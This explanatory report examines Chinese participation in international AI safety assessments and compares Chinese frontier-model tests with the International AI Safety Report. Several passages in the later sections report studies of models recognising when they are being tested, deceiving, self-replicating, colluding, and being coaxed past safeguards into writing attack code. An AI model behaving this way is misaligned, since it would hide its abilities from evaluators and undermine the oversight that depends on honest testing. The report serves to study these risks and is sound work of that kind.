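# Chinese participation in shared scientific assessments and research agendas on AI risk

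## What are the shared assessments of AI risk, and who takes part from China?

Since 2023, scientists from many countries have worked on joint documents about the dangers of advanced AI. The main ones are the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence; the Singapore Consensus, which lists research priorities; and the assessments of a scientific panel that the United Nations created in 2025. Researchers at Chinese institutions take part while China and the United States compete in AI. If scientists on both sides accept the same findings, their governments have a common starting point for rules or talks. How useful that agreement is depends on the kind of document and on whom the scientists represented.

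### Kinds of document and kinds of signature

An evidence review sets out what researchers know about a risk, how sure they are and what they have yet to find out, while a research agenda sets out what they should study next. Scientists can usually agree on an agenda more easily. Two researchers may both sign an agenda that calls for better tests for loss of control (when AI systems act outside human control and people find it hard or impossible to regain it), even though one expects it within years and the other doubts it will ever happen. A review has to estimate the likelihood or report that experts disagree.

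Frontier risk means severe risk from the most capable AI models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of control. The term excludes many other concerns about AI, including biased decisions and lost privacy.

A scientist's signature also differs from a government's endorsement. In November 2023 the Chinese government joined the United States, Britain and others in the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Earlier that year Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a one-sentence public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He signed only for himself, as do the scientists who sign the joint scientific documents, though personal and official positions are less separate in China than this suggests. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built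 Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest point out that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and that research priorities stay aligned with national goals.

### The three shared assessments

Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for the International AI Safety Report, and Britain engaged the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The first full edition came out in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed that autumn, the *First key update* (2025) on capabilities and the *Second key update* (2025) on safeguards. The latest full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. It is narrower than the first, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. That category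 is still wider than frontier risk, since it includes scams and effects on jobs. More than 30 people wrote the text with full discretion over its content, and they made no policy recommendations. An Expert Advisory Panel commented on drafts without approving them. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one panel member (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The 29 countries include China but not the United States.

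The Singapore Consensus began at a one-day meeting on 26 April 2025, which the Singapore government convened to settle which technical problems in AI safety most need work. *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, reports more than 100 attendees, and *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by Singapore officials, says they came from 11 countries. The organisers called the result a living document and have since replaced it. After a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in July. The 2025 text sorted research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The new edition adds societal resilience, arguing that growing numbers of incidents have shown prevention alone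 to be insufficient. A companion report covers the management of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The main text describes itself as a complement to the Report and "not a policy document", and its contributors speak for themselves, not for their employers.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, following up on a commitment member states had made in the Global Digital Compact a year earlier. In February 2026 it appointed 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, with no more than two of any nationality. According to the panel's *FAQ*, members serve in a personal capacity, assess the opportunities and risks of non-military AI, and do not prescribe policy. The UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. The panel's first report, the *Preliminary Report* of 1 July 2026, covers seven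 fields, from economics to child safety. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported Bengio's statement that science cannot yet guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

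These three efforts overlap. Bengio chairs the Report, co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, which took much of its material from the Report. A point that appears in all three is therefore less strongly confirmed than if three separate groups had made it.

### The Chinese institutions

The same Chinese names recur across these documents and in Chinese policy. They differ a great deal in how near they stand to decisions.

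| Institution | What it is | Distance from decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | State regulator of the internet, and lead regulator of AI | Makes and enforces rules |
| TC260 | National cybersecurity standards committee | Writes standards and guidance under the CAC |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the industry ministry | Tests models and drafts standards; cannot issue binding rules |
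| Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research academy | Advises through individual scientists |
| Tsinghua University | Public university in Beijing | Advises through professors with access to leaders |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Carries out research and model tests |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Institute serving the Beijing municipality | Appears to test models; no national authority |
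| Concordia AI | Private organisation in Beijing | No formal role |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of eight existing bodies | Represents China abroad and advises; official status unclear |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) shares responsibility for binding decisions on AI with the industry and science ministries. It led the drafting of China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require companies to assess their systems before offering them to the public. Singer and colleagues note that these assessments mainly concern politically sensitive output, which is far from the dangers that Bengio and his co-writers focus on.

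TC260 has moved closer to addressing frontier risk. It issued the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025 and 2026. A January 2025 draft plan mapped 24 existing and future standards and proposed new ones on loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. CAICT works more directly with companies. In December 2024, an industry alliance close to CAICT obtained voluntary safety commitments from 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. CAICT then asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by mid-March.

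In China, academics are a main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership. Zeng Yi, for example, has a post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee on AI governance, and directs Beijing-AISI, roughly the capital's equivalent of a national safety institute. Because one person can appear under several institutions, a count of Chinese institutions will overstate the number of independent Chinese voices. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) lists Zeng under both the Academy and Beijing-AISI. Zeng led that report jointly with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-hosted international body. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, appears under Tsinghua in the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 and under the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute in the Singapore Consensus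 five months later.

The 2026 Singapore list also names no contributor representing the CAC or TC260. Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions, and two contributors are from CAICT. Concordia AI, which has no official standing, supplied one of the three lead writers and is the only Chinese organisation with staff among the writing coordinators and the secretariat. Whatever the Chinese participants learn or concede in Singapore can therefore reach rule-makers only indirectly.

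### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to a safety institute

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at Bletchley. These are government bodies that study the risks of advanced models and test for them. Ten jurisdictions had one by February 2025, when eight Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA alongside the Paris AI Action Summit and presented it as China's equivalent. The founders were Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation; three state-backed laboratories (the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute); and two government think tanks (CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development).

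Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, attribute CnAISDA's network structure to domestic politics. During 2024 several groups were bidding to become the national institute. New bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that purported to represent a Chinese safety institute. A coalition let the government avoid choosing among them and decide later who, if anyone, should supervise frontier models. It was also inexpensive. In mid-2025 CnAISDA did not appear to have its own staff or budget, while the British institute had about £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The political explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, since Canada, France and India also spread the work across existing institutes without having China's particular rivalries.

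The CnAISDA network is aimed at a foreign audience. Several members test models, but in mid-2025 CnAISDA itself did no testing, and its website was only in English. Its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. Its launch document went further than many government texts by including a call for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

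It is unclear how much of the Chinese state supports CnAISDA. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote at the time of the launch that it had government support. Concordia AI found wide coverage in state media but, as of early 2025, no public endorsement from a government representative. Singer and colleagues could not determine which department had backed it, but thought it might be the state planning commission. The network rarely appears by name in the shared documents. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists all of the network's leading figures under their home institutions.

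Three people did much to bring it about, and their standing matters more than the organisation's. Xue Lan, the closest of the three to policy, is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue chaired the science ministry's expert committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a demand that AI always remain under human control. Xue also leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which co-hosted the Paris launch.

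Yao's influence comes from his scientific prestige. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and President Xi Jinping has written him a public letter of praise. He helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists issue joint warnings. He gives the same warnings in China, telling the audience at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

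Fu works on the diplomatic side. She heads a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks on AI and security with American think tanks, and she has publicly championed CnAISDA, although its website does not list her. In her article announcing the network, she defended open-source models, an area of Chinese strength, against Bengio's warnings that releasing powerful ones could lead to catastrophe. She argued that open models may be easier to misuse, but that outsiders can also find their faults more easily.

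It is uncertain whether CnAISDA influences China's leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring and emergency response. Singer and colleagues read the session as a sign that CnAISDA may be gaining influence. The session took place two months after the network's launch, which is consistent with their reading but does not show that the network influenced the leadership. They also think Beijing backed the network mainly to secure a place in international discussions.

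### Timeline, November 2023 to November 2026

- **November 2023:** China signs the Bletchley Declaration. Governments at the summit request the Report.
- **May 2024:** At the Seoul summit, AI developers promise to set risk thresholds for their models. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signs.
- **July 2024:** The Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years, adopts the goal of an AI safety supervision system.
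- **September 2024:** TC260 publishes the first AI Safety Governance Framework. UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact.
- **January 2025:** The first full edition of the Report appears.
- **February 2025:** CnAISDA launches in Paris. China signs the summit's final statement; the United States and Britain do not.
- **April 2025:** The first Singapore meeting produces the Singapore Consensus.
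- **August 2025:** The General Assembly creates the UN Scientific Panel.
- **October and November 2025:** Bengio's team issues two updates to the Report.
- **February 2026:** The second full edition of the Report appears. The General Assembly appoints the UN panel's members, who elect their co-chairs on 3 March.
- **May 2026:** Scientists meet again in Singapore and revise the Consensus, which comes out in July.
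- **July 2026:** The UN panel releases its preliminary report, days before governments meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- **November 2026:** The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, travels to Barbados to co-host a summit on AI safety, set for 23 November. At that autumn's General Assembly 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, against three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

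## Who from China works on the International AI Safety Report, and what can they change?

Four people at institutions in mainland China worked on the 2026 edition of the Report. Zeng Yi, listed among the contributors as Yi Zeng, sits on the Expert Advisory Panel as the Chinese government's nominee. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, are senior advisers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is the only one of the four in the writing group. None of them could veto a finding.

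### How the Report gets written

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), published three months after the Bletchley summit, sets out the procedure. The chair, Bengio, decides the scope, picks the writers and has the last word on the content, including the final wording. He also appoints the senior advisers, established researchers who guide the writers, but does not choose the panel's members.

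Bengio and colleagues report that subject specialists reviewed early drafts of the 2026 edition. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The panel gave "technical feedback only". The writers and the chair used the comments they thought appropriate. The Chinese government's nominee therefore commented at the same stage as reviewers from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the writers were free to reject comments from any of them.

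According to the 2026 edition, the writing team holds this freedom jointly under Bengio's leadership, which is slightly less centralised than the written rule. That would mean Ng was one of 33 writers who shared in the decisions.

Panel members may have more influence at the start of an edition than at the end. The rules require at least two panel meetings for each edition. Bengio, the chair, thanked members in the interim edition of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), for first shaping the scope and later commenting on the full draft. A decision about scope can remove a whole subject, whereas a late comment usually affects a sentence or a paragraph. Bengio attributes the narrower scope of the 2026 edition to "extensive consultation" but does not say who asked for the change.

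Britain, unlike China, helps staff the secretariat that runs the project day to day. For the 2026 edition the secretariat had 14 staff, nine from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Under the 2024 rules it advises the chair on the choice of writers, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that neither governments nor industry influenced the content, and no public evidence contradicts this. Still, officials who coordinate edits are closer to the text than those who send in comments. Britain has agreed with the other countries to keep this job until they settle on a permanent international home for it.

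Governments present their own views only in the forewords. Ministers from Britain and from the country hosting the next summit (South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026) have written these. China has hosted none of the summits, and no Chinese official has written a foreword.

Early publicity made the governments' role sound larger than it is. The UK government's February 2024 press release introducing the panel, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, quoted Bengio as saying that the Bletchley countries "will all have a hand in its writing". The release also cited the UN climate panel as a model for the Report's principles. But Britain did not copy that panel's practice of having governments approve a report's summary line by line. A government can argue against a finding in the Report but cannot remove it.

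### What each of the four can do

Zeng is the only one of the four whom the Chinese government chose, and has held the seat since the panel began. Several governments nominated officials. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 lists a departmental chief scientific adviser for Britain, an executive of the media and technology regulator for Singapore, and a Department of Commerce lawyer for the United States. China nominated an academic who also has official duties. According to Responsible AI UK's biographical page *Professor Yi Zeng*, Zeng sits on the AI ethics sub-committee of China's national science ethics committee and on the national AI governance committee. Zeng has also advised the UN, UNESCO and the World Health Organization on AI. Someone with these posts could pass on the views of Chinese ministries, but it is not public whether Zeng consults them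 before commenting.

Bengio, the Report's chair, invited Yao and Zhang as advisers. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the three had published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), along with Xue Lan and Sören Mindermann, who became the Report's first scientific lead. Yao and Zhang's scientific standing would have justified the invitation anyway, and the rules ask for experts with a breadth of views. But because both had already joined Bengio in warning about advanced AI, their presence is weak evidence that Chinese scientists in general share the Report's concerns. The adviser group as a whole is more mixed and includes Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a well-known critic of predictions of AI catastrophe.

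Ng counts as a Chinese contributor through Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. The 2026 writing team had two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a wider writing group of 24. Ng was in the wider group, and nobody above it works at a Chinese institution. Members of the wider group can still do substantial work. For example, the University of Cambridge reports that Tiancheng Hu, a doctoral student there, co-wrote the section on current capabilities. The contributor list does not match writers to sections, so Ng's share of the text is unknown.

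Ng's experience may count for more than rank. Ng was one of only four of the interim edition's 17 writers who were also on the 2026 writing team. Ng had been the only writer who followed Chinese AI policy closely, until Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who led the study of CnAISDA, joined for 2026. Singer works for an American think tank, so the team's knowledge of China grew without any increase in Chinese participation.

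### The Chinese share of three editions

The same four people appear in all three editions, while the groups around them have changed in size.

| Role | Interim edition, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Advisory Panel | 1 of 32 (Zeng) | 1 of 33 (Zeng) | 1 of 32 (Zeng) |
| Writers, including leads | 1 of 17 (Ng) | 1 of 30 (Ng) | 1 of 33 (Ng) |
| Senior advisers | 2 of 26 (Yao, Zhang) | 2 of 32 (Yao, Zhang) | 2 of 24 (Yao, Zhang) |
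| Company reviewers | No companies took part | 1 of 14 (Zhipu AI) | 0 of 18 |
| Civil-society reviewers | A few British bodies only | 0 of 19 | 0 of 30 |

China's share of the writers fell from about 6% to 3% as the team grew. Its share of the senior advisers rose from just under 8% to just over 8%, because Bengio made the group smaller after January 2025 but kept both Yao and Zhang. These shares represent so few people that one appointment or departure would double most of them or reduce them to zero.

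Counting Hong Kong would change the trend. Leila Khalatbari of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology was a writer in 2024 and 2025, and Pascale Fung of the same university advised on the interim edition before moving to Meta. Neither was on the 2026 list. The lists give employers, not birthplaces, so they can't be used to reliably count Chinese-born researchers who work abroad.

Bengio and colleagues credit 92 authors on the 2026 edition, including the panel and the advisers. Four of them work in mainland China, but three of those four commented on the text and did not draft it. According to its disclaimer, the Report does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or supporting government, so Zeng's name on it does not mean that Beijing endorses it, or Yao's that Yao agrees with every finding.

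The two updates of autumn 2025 had smaller writing teams, with 18 people on the *First key update* and 13 on the *Second key update*. Neither team had a Chinese writer, and Ng was on neither. Yao and Zhang remained as advisers on both updates. The *Second key update* put open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, less than a year behind the leading closed models and called the techniques for limiting their misuse immature. Chinese companies are among the main developers of open models, so a writer who knew those companies well would have been useful.

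### Why no Chinese organisation reviewed the 2026 edition

Bengio kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited companies and civil-society groups to submit evidence for the next one. Zhipu AI, the Beijing company that had signed the Seoul commitments, was among the 14 company reviewers of the January 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). The secretariat also thanked Concordia AI for its comments. A year later the list had grown to 18 companies and 30 civil-society bodies, with newcomers from South Korea, India and several African countries but none based in mainland China.

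About 70 individuals also reviewed the 2026 text informally, and the acknowledgements do not list their employers. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, had worked closely with Zeng on the World Internet Conference report. This gives the review an indirect link to Chinese researchers, but it does not replace a review by a Chinese laboratory.

Neither Bengio's team nor any Chinese organisation appears to have explained the gap. The best clue is the Australian government's web page for the second International AI Safety Report update, which lists four Australian contributors from industry and civil society beside the country's panel member, Liming Zhu. All four are among the 2026 reviewers, which would fit a system where panel members or their governments suggest reviewers from their own countries. If so, Beijing may have suggested nobody, or the organisations it suggested may have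 declined. But one government's web page is thin evidence, and the organisers may not have approached any Chinese company. Zhipu's part in the previous edition shows only that they had no general bar on Chinese reviewers in 2025.

The gap is most serious for open-weight models, which the 2026 edition covers in a separate section. Meta and Hugging Face, an American company that hosts such models, reviewed the draft. DeepSeek did not, although Bengio's note in the January 2025 edition had singled out its R1 model as evidence of falling costs. Reviewers from Chinese laboratories could have corrected errors about their safeguards or supplied test results that outsiders lack. They would also have had a commercial interest in a favourable account of open release, as Meta does.

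### Recording a disagreement

When panel members disagree about the text, the chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Only panel members can do this, and Zeng is the only one among the Chinese contributors.

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, made both entries on the last page of the interim edition, headed "Differing views". In the first, he objected that the tone was excessively negative and could leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In the second, he asked future editions to examine how generative AI affects information, education and democracy, and to cover human-rights assessments, whose absence he considered a significant omission. Zeng recorded no dissent. The contents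 pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no such appendix, but the rules also allow dissents in footnotes.

It is unclear whether the option to record dissent still exists. Britain wrote the 2024 rules for the first report only and intended to revise them before any later one, but no revised version seems to be public. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page (2024) still linked to the original rules after a July 2025 update, when work on the second report was under way. The 2026 edition's account of its review process does not mention recorded dissent.

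Zeng's silence may mean that Zeng agreed with the text or that the writers had already dealt with any objections. A government nominee may also see little point in a public objection that obliges nobody to change anything. Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, asked for wider coverage of social effects, but the 2026 edition was narrower than the one before it, which supports this last explanation.

### How the United States left the panel

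The American nominee for the first two editions was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. The British notice of July 2025 named Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the same department, as the American member. The Trump administration had been in office for more than five months by then, so it seems to have kept the seat and changed the nominee. The two updates that autumn still referred to 30 countries on the panel. The February 2026 edition had 29, with no American.

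Bengio confirmed that month that the United States had made this decision. He said it had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Signing is not a step in the published procedure, so he presumably meant that the United States did not want its nominee on the list. The Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment, and its reasons are unknown. It may have objected to something in the text. The decision may also have been part of the administration's wider withdrawal from international bodies and agreements, including the World Health Organization.

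The Report was published despite Washington's refusal, and Americans still worked on it. At least ten of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition were at American universities or think tanks, as were nine of the 24 senior advisers. Company reviewers included Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. China had a government nominee, one writer and two advisers. Researchers in the United States therefore had far more opportunity to shape the text than researchers in China, even though China had a seat on the panel and the United States did not. A government's seat shows that it is willing to be associated with the Report, but is a poor guide to how much its country's scientists contribute.

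### What the Chinese contributors argued for

None of the four appears to have said publicly what they asked Bengio's team to add, remove or reword. The secretariat collects the panel's comments but does not seem to have published them. It does not publish the drafts sent to the panel either, so nobody outside the project can compare what Zeng, Yao or Zhang read with the final report.

Name lists do not show how much influence each contributor had. Yao could have altered a chapter with one well-argued comment, while Zeng could have attended every meeting without changing the text. Ng probably had some influence as a writer, but the lists do not show which passages Ng wrote. Useful evidence would include the panel's comments with the writers' replies, a record of who drafted each section, and interviews with the contributors about particular changes. A less direct test is to check whether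 the Report's findings agree with those of Chinese laboratories that tested models themselves.

China's seat on the panel may do more to spread the Report's findings in China than to bring Chinese views into the Report. Britain's July 2025 notice says that members "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". Zeng's official posts in China make this easier. Yao, as a senior adviser, has no such duty but has better access to the top leadership. The notice does not require members to report on this work, so any evidence that Zeng has done it would have to come from Chinese documents and media.

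## Do Chinese tests of AI models find the same dangers as the International AI Safety Report?

Chinese laboratories have found mostly the same abilities in AI models as the Report's 2026 edition describes. They have tested whether models can help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, manipulate people, or behave in ways that could lead to loss of control. The clearest disagreement is about urgency. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, ranks loss of control below data leaks from chatbots as a governance priority.

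### What the Report found on four risks

Bengio and colleagues are most definite about cyberattacks. AI systems can find flaws in software and write malicious code, and security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish without human help, and they left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

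The main finding on biological and chemical weapons is that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. It remains uncertain how much this raises the real danger, since anyone making such a weapon still faces practical barriers. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, features that caveat prominently.

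In experiments on manipulation, AI-written text changed people's beliefs about as well as human-written text. The International AI Safety Report found documented cases of AI being used to manipulate people in the real world, but no sign that this was widespread. It concluded that current systems show early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, though not enough to cause it, and that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. It also warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

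### Who tests models in China

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the broadest set of tests, based on a risk framework it wrote with Concordia AI. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) covers seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

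The laboratory updated this work on 15 February 2026 with version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). It adds more complex cyberattack tests, examines what happens when AI agents expand their own memory and tools, and tests ways to reduce the risks. But it covers only five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. On its project page, Shanghai AI Lab calls the new version an incremental update and still lists seven areas, so it probably just did not rerun the tests for the other two. Its published result on biological and chemical risks therefore dates from July 2025.

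In late 2025, Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks risk trends in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, but not manipulation.

CAICT is closest to government. On 24 November 2025 it published a report on AI safety, along with security tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* summarised both in English.

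Zeng Yi, the Chinese government's nominee to the Report's panel, also tests models. He is the last-named of the 21 researchers behind *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a frontier-risk evaluation that appeared in the same month as the Report's 2026 edition. All but one of them list Beijing-AISI, the institute Zeng directs, as an employer.

### How a test score becomes a warning

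Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts models into three zones, separated by two lines. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk the laboratory considers intolerable. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone, and developers can release them with routine monitoring. Between the lines, developers should add protections and limit access. Above the red line, they should stop developing or releasing the model. To place a line, the laboratory considers where the model will operate, who or what might cause the harm, and what the model can do, so the same test score can be acceptable in one setting and worrying in another.

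In July 2025 every model that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested was in the green or yellow zone. That result depends heavily on where the laboratory set the boundaries between zones. With stricter boundaries, the same test results could put some of the models in the red zone.

Concordia AI instead combines two scores for each model into a numerical risk index. The capability score measures what the model can do in a dangerous field, and the safety score measures how well it resists misuse or behaves honestly. Concordia draws on several tests in each field, so its calculation is more complicated than the example below, which shows how the two scores interact.

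Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 for capability and 80 out of 100 for safety. The index multiplies capability by the share of protection that is missing, so it is 40 × 0.20 = 8. A year later the developer releases a model that scores 60 for capability and still 80 for safety. Its index is 60 × 0.20 = 12, which is 50% higher even though the safeguards are no worse. With a yellow line at 10, the first model would be in the green zone and the second in the yellow. Raising the new model's safety score to 90 would lower its index to 6.

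Open-weight models are a special case because users can strip out most of their safeguards. If that lowers a model's safety score to 20, its index rises from 12 to 48 by the same arithmetic. In Concordia AI's first report, on the third quarter of 2025, open-weight and closed models had similar safety scores except on biological risks, where open-weight models did notably worse. That comparison is weak evidence about models that users have since modified.

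The first report also found that the highest index any model had reached so far rose over the previous year by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. This running maximum cannot fall, and it can rise even while most developers' models become less risky. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout.

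In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These findings seem to conflict, but both could be true if abilities grew faster than safeguards. However, the platform also changed between the two updates. Concordia launched version 2.0 on 19 July, according to *AI Safety in China*.

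The tests used a year earlier left little room for a severalfold rise in capability scores. The best models already scored about 90 out of 100 on two of the three cyberattack tests. A severalfold rise would require weaker safeguards in the riskiest models, harder tests or a new scale. The direction of the August finding is plausible, but its size is hard to compare with the increases of 2025.

### The findings compared

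| Risk | The Report, February 2026 | Chinese findings | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Attackers already use AI; no known attack by AI alone | Shanghai AI Laboratory: no model over the yellow line. CAICT: 11 of 15 coding models at medium or high risk | Yes, once the tests' different aims are taken into account |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Companies could not rule out meaningful help to novices | Shanghai AI Laboratory: could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. Concordia AI: some models beat experts, and many refuse too little | Yes; CAICT's 2025 report does not discuss the risk |
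| Manipulation | As persuasive as human writing in experiments; real use not widespread | Shanghai AI Laboratory: most models in the yellow zone | Yes on ability, but from one Chinese laboratory |
| Loss of control | Early signs only; experts disagree on likelihood | Shanghai AI Laboratory: most models green, some reasoning models yellow. CAICT: low likelihood soon, medium-low priority | Yes on current ability, less so on urgency |

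### Cyberattack

The Chinese results on cyberattack look inconsistent because the tests measured different things. Shanghai AI Laboratory put every model in the green zone in July 2025, while CAICT rated two coding models as high risk and nine as medium that November.

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, with colleagues from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, built a benchmark called PACEbench to test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack itself. They thought existing tests were too easy and artificial. The seven frontier models they tested succeeded on some simple tasks with a single vulnerability but did much worse in networks with several machines, and none got past real defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real-world attacks.

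CAICT tested whether models would help someone who asked for malicious code. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when users tried more sophisticated ways of getting around their safeguards. A model can fail at running an attack alone and still write harmful code for a beginner, so both results can be correct. They also fit Bengio and colleagues' finding that attackers were using AI but no one had reported a fully autonomous attack.

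CAICT tested open-source models from three companies and published most of the results without naming the model, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes. This limits the grades as evidence, because outsiders can see that two models did badly but cannot check whether another laboratory would agree.

PACEbench's reassuring conclusion was soon out of date. In July 2026 the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released on 16 June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber abilities as level with those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only four months earlier, and called its performance on safeguards and security mixed. In August Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back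 the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the delay.

The 2025 and 2026 findings therefore differ mostly because they cover different dates and models. The top scores Concordia AI recorded were already rising fast in 2025. In one year the top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 25 to 40 on a set of hacking competition tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw the same trend. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first completed expert-level cyber tasks, which usually require a person to have ten or more years of experience, in 2025. In 2023 models had managed only apprentice-level tasks.

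Staff from Z.ai and Concordia AI have since jointly written rules for such releases, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026). The partnership gives Concordia access to a leading developer, but it also makes Concordia a less independent judge of that developer's models.

### Biological and chemical misuse

The Chinese and international findings are closest here, even in their wording. Western companies told Bengio and colleagues, in effect, that they could not rule out their models giving novices meaningful help. Shanghai AI Laboratory said it could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone, and that it would need to study in detail how an attack might happen before saying more. Both statements report a lack of evidence that the models are safe, not evidence that a model has helped anyone make a weapon.

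Concordia AI reported that in the third quarter of 2025, four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, did better than human experts at finding errors in biological laboratory procedures. Two models beat experts on tests about planning cloning experiments. GPT-5 scored 71.5 on understanding DNA and protein sequences, close to the human level of 79. AISI similarly found that models outperformed experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work.

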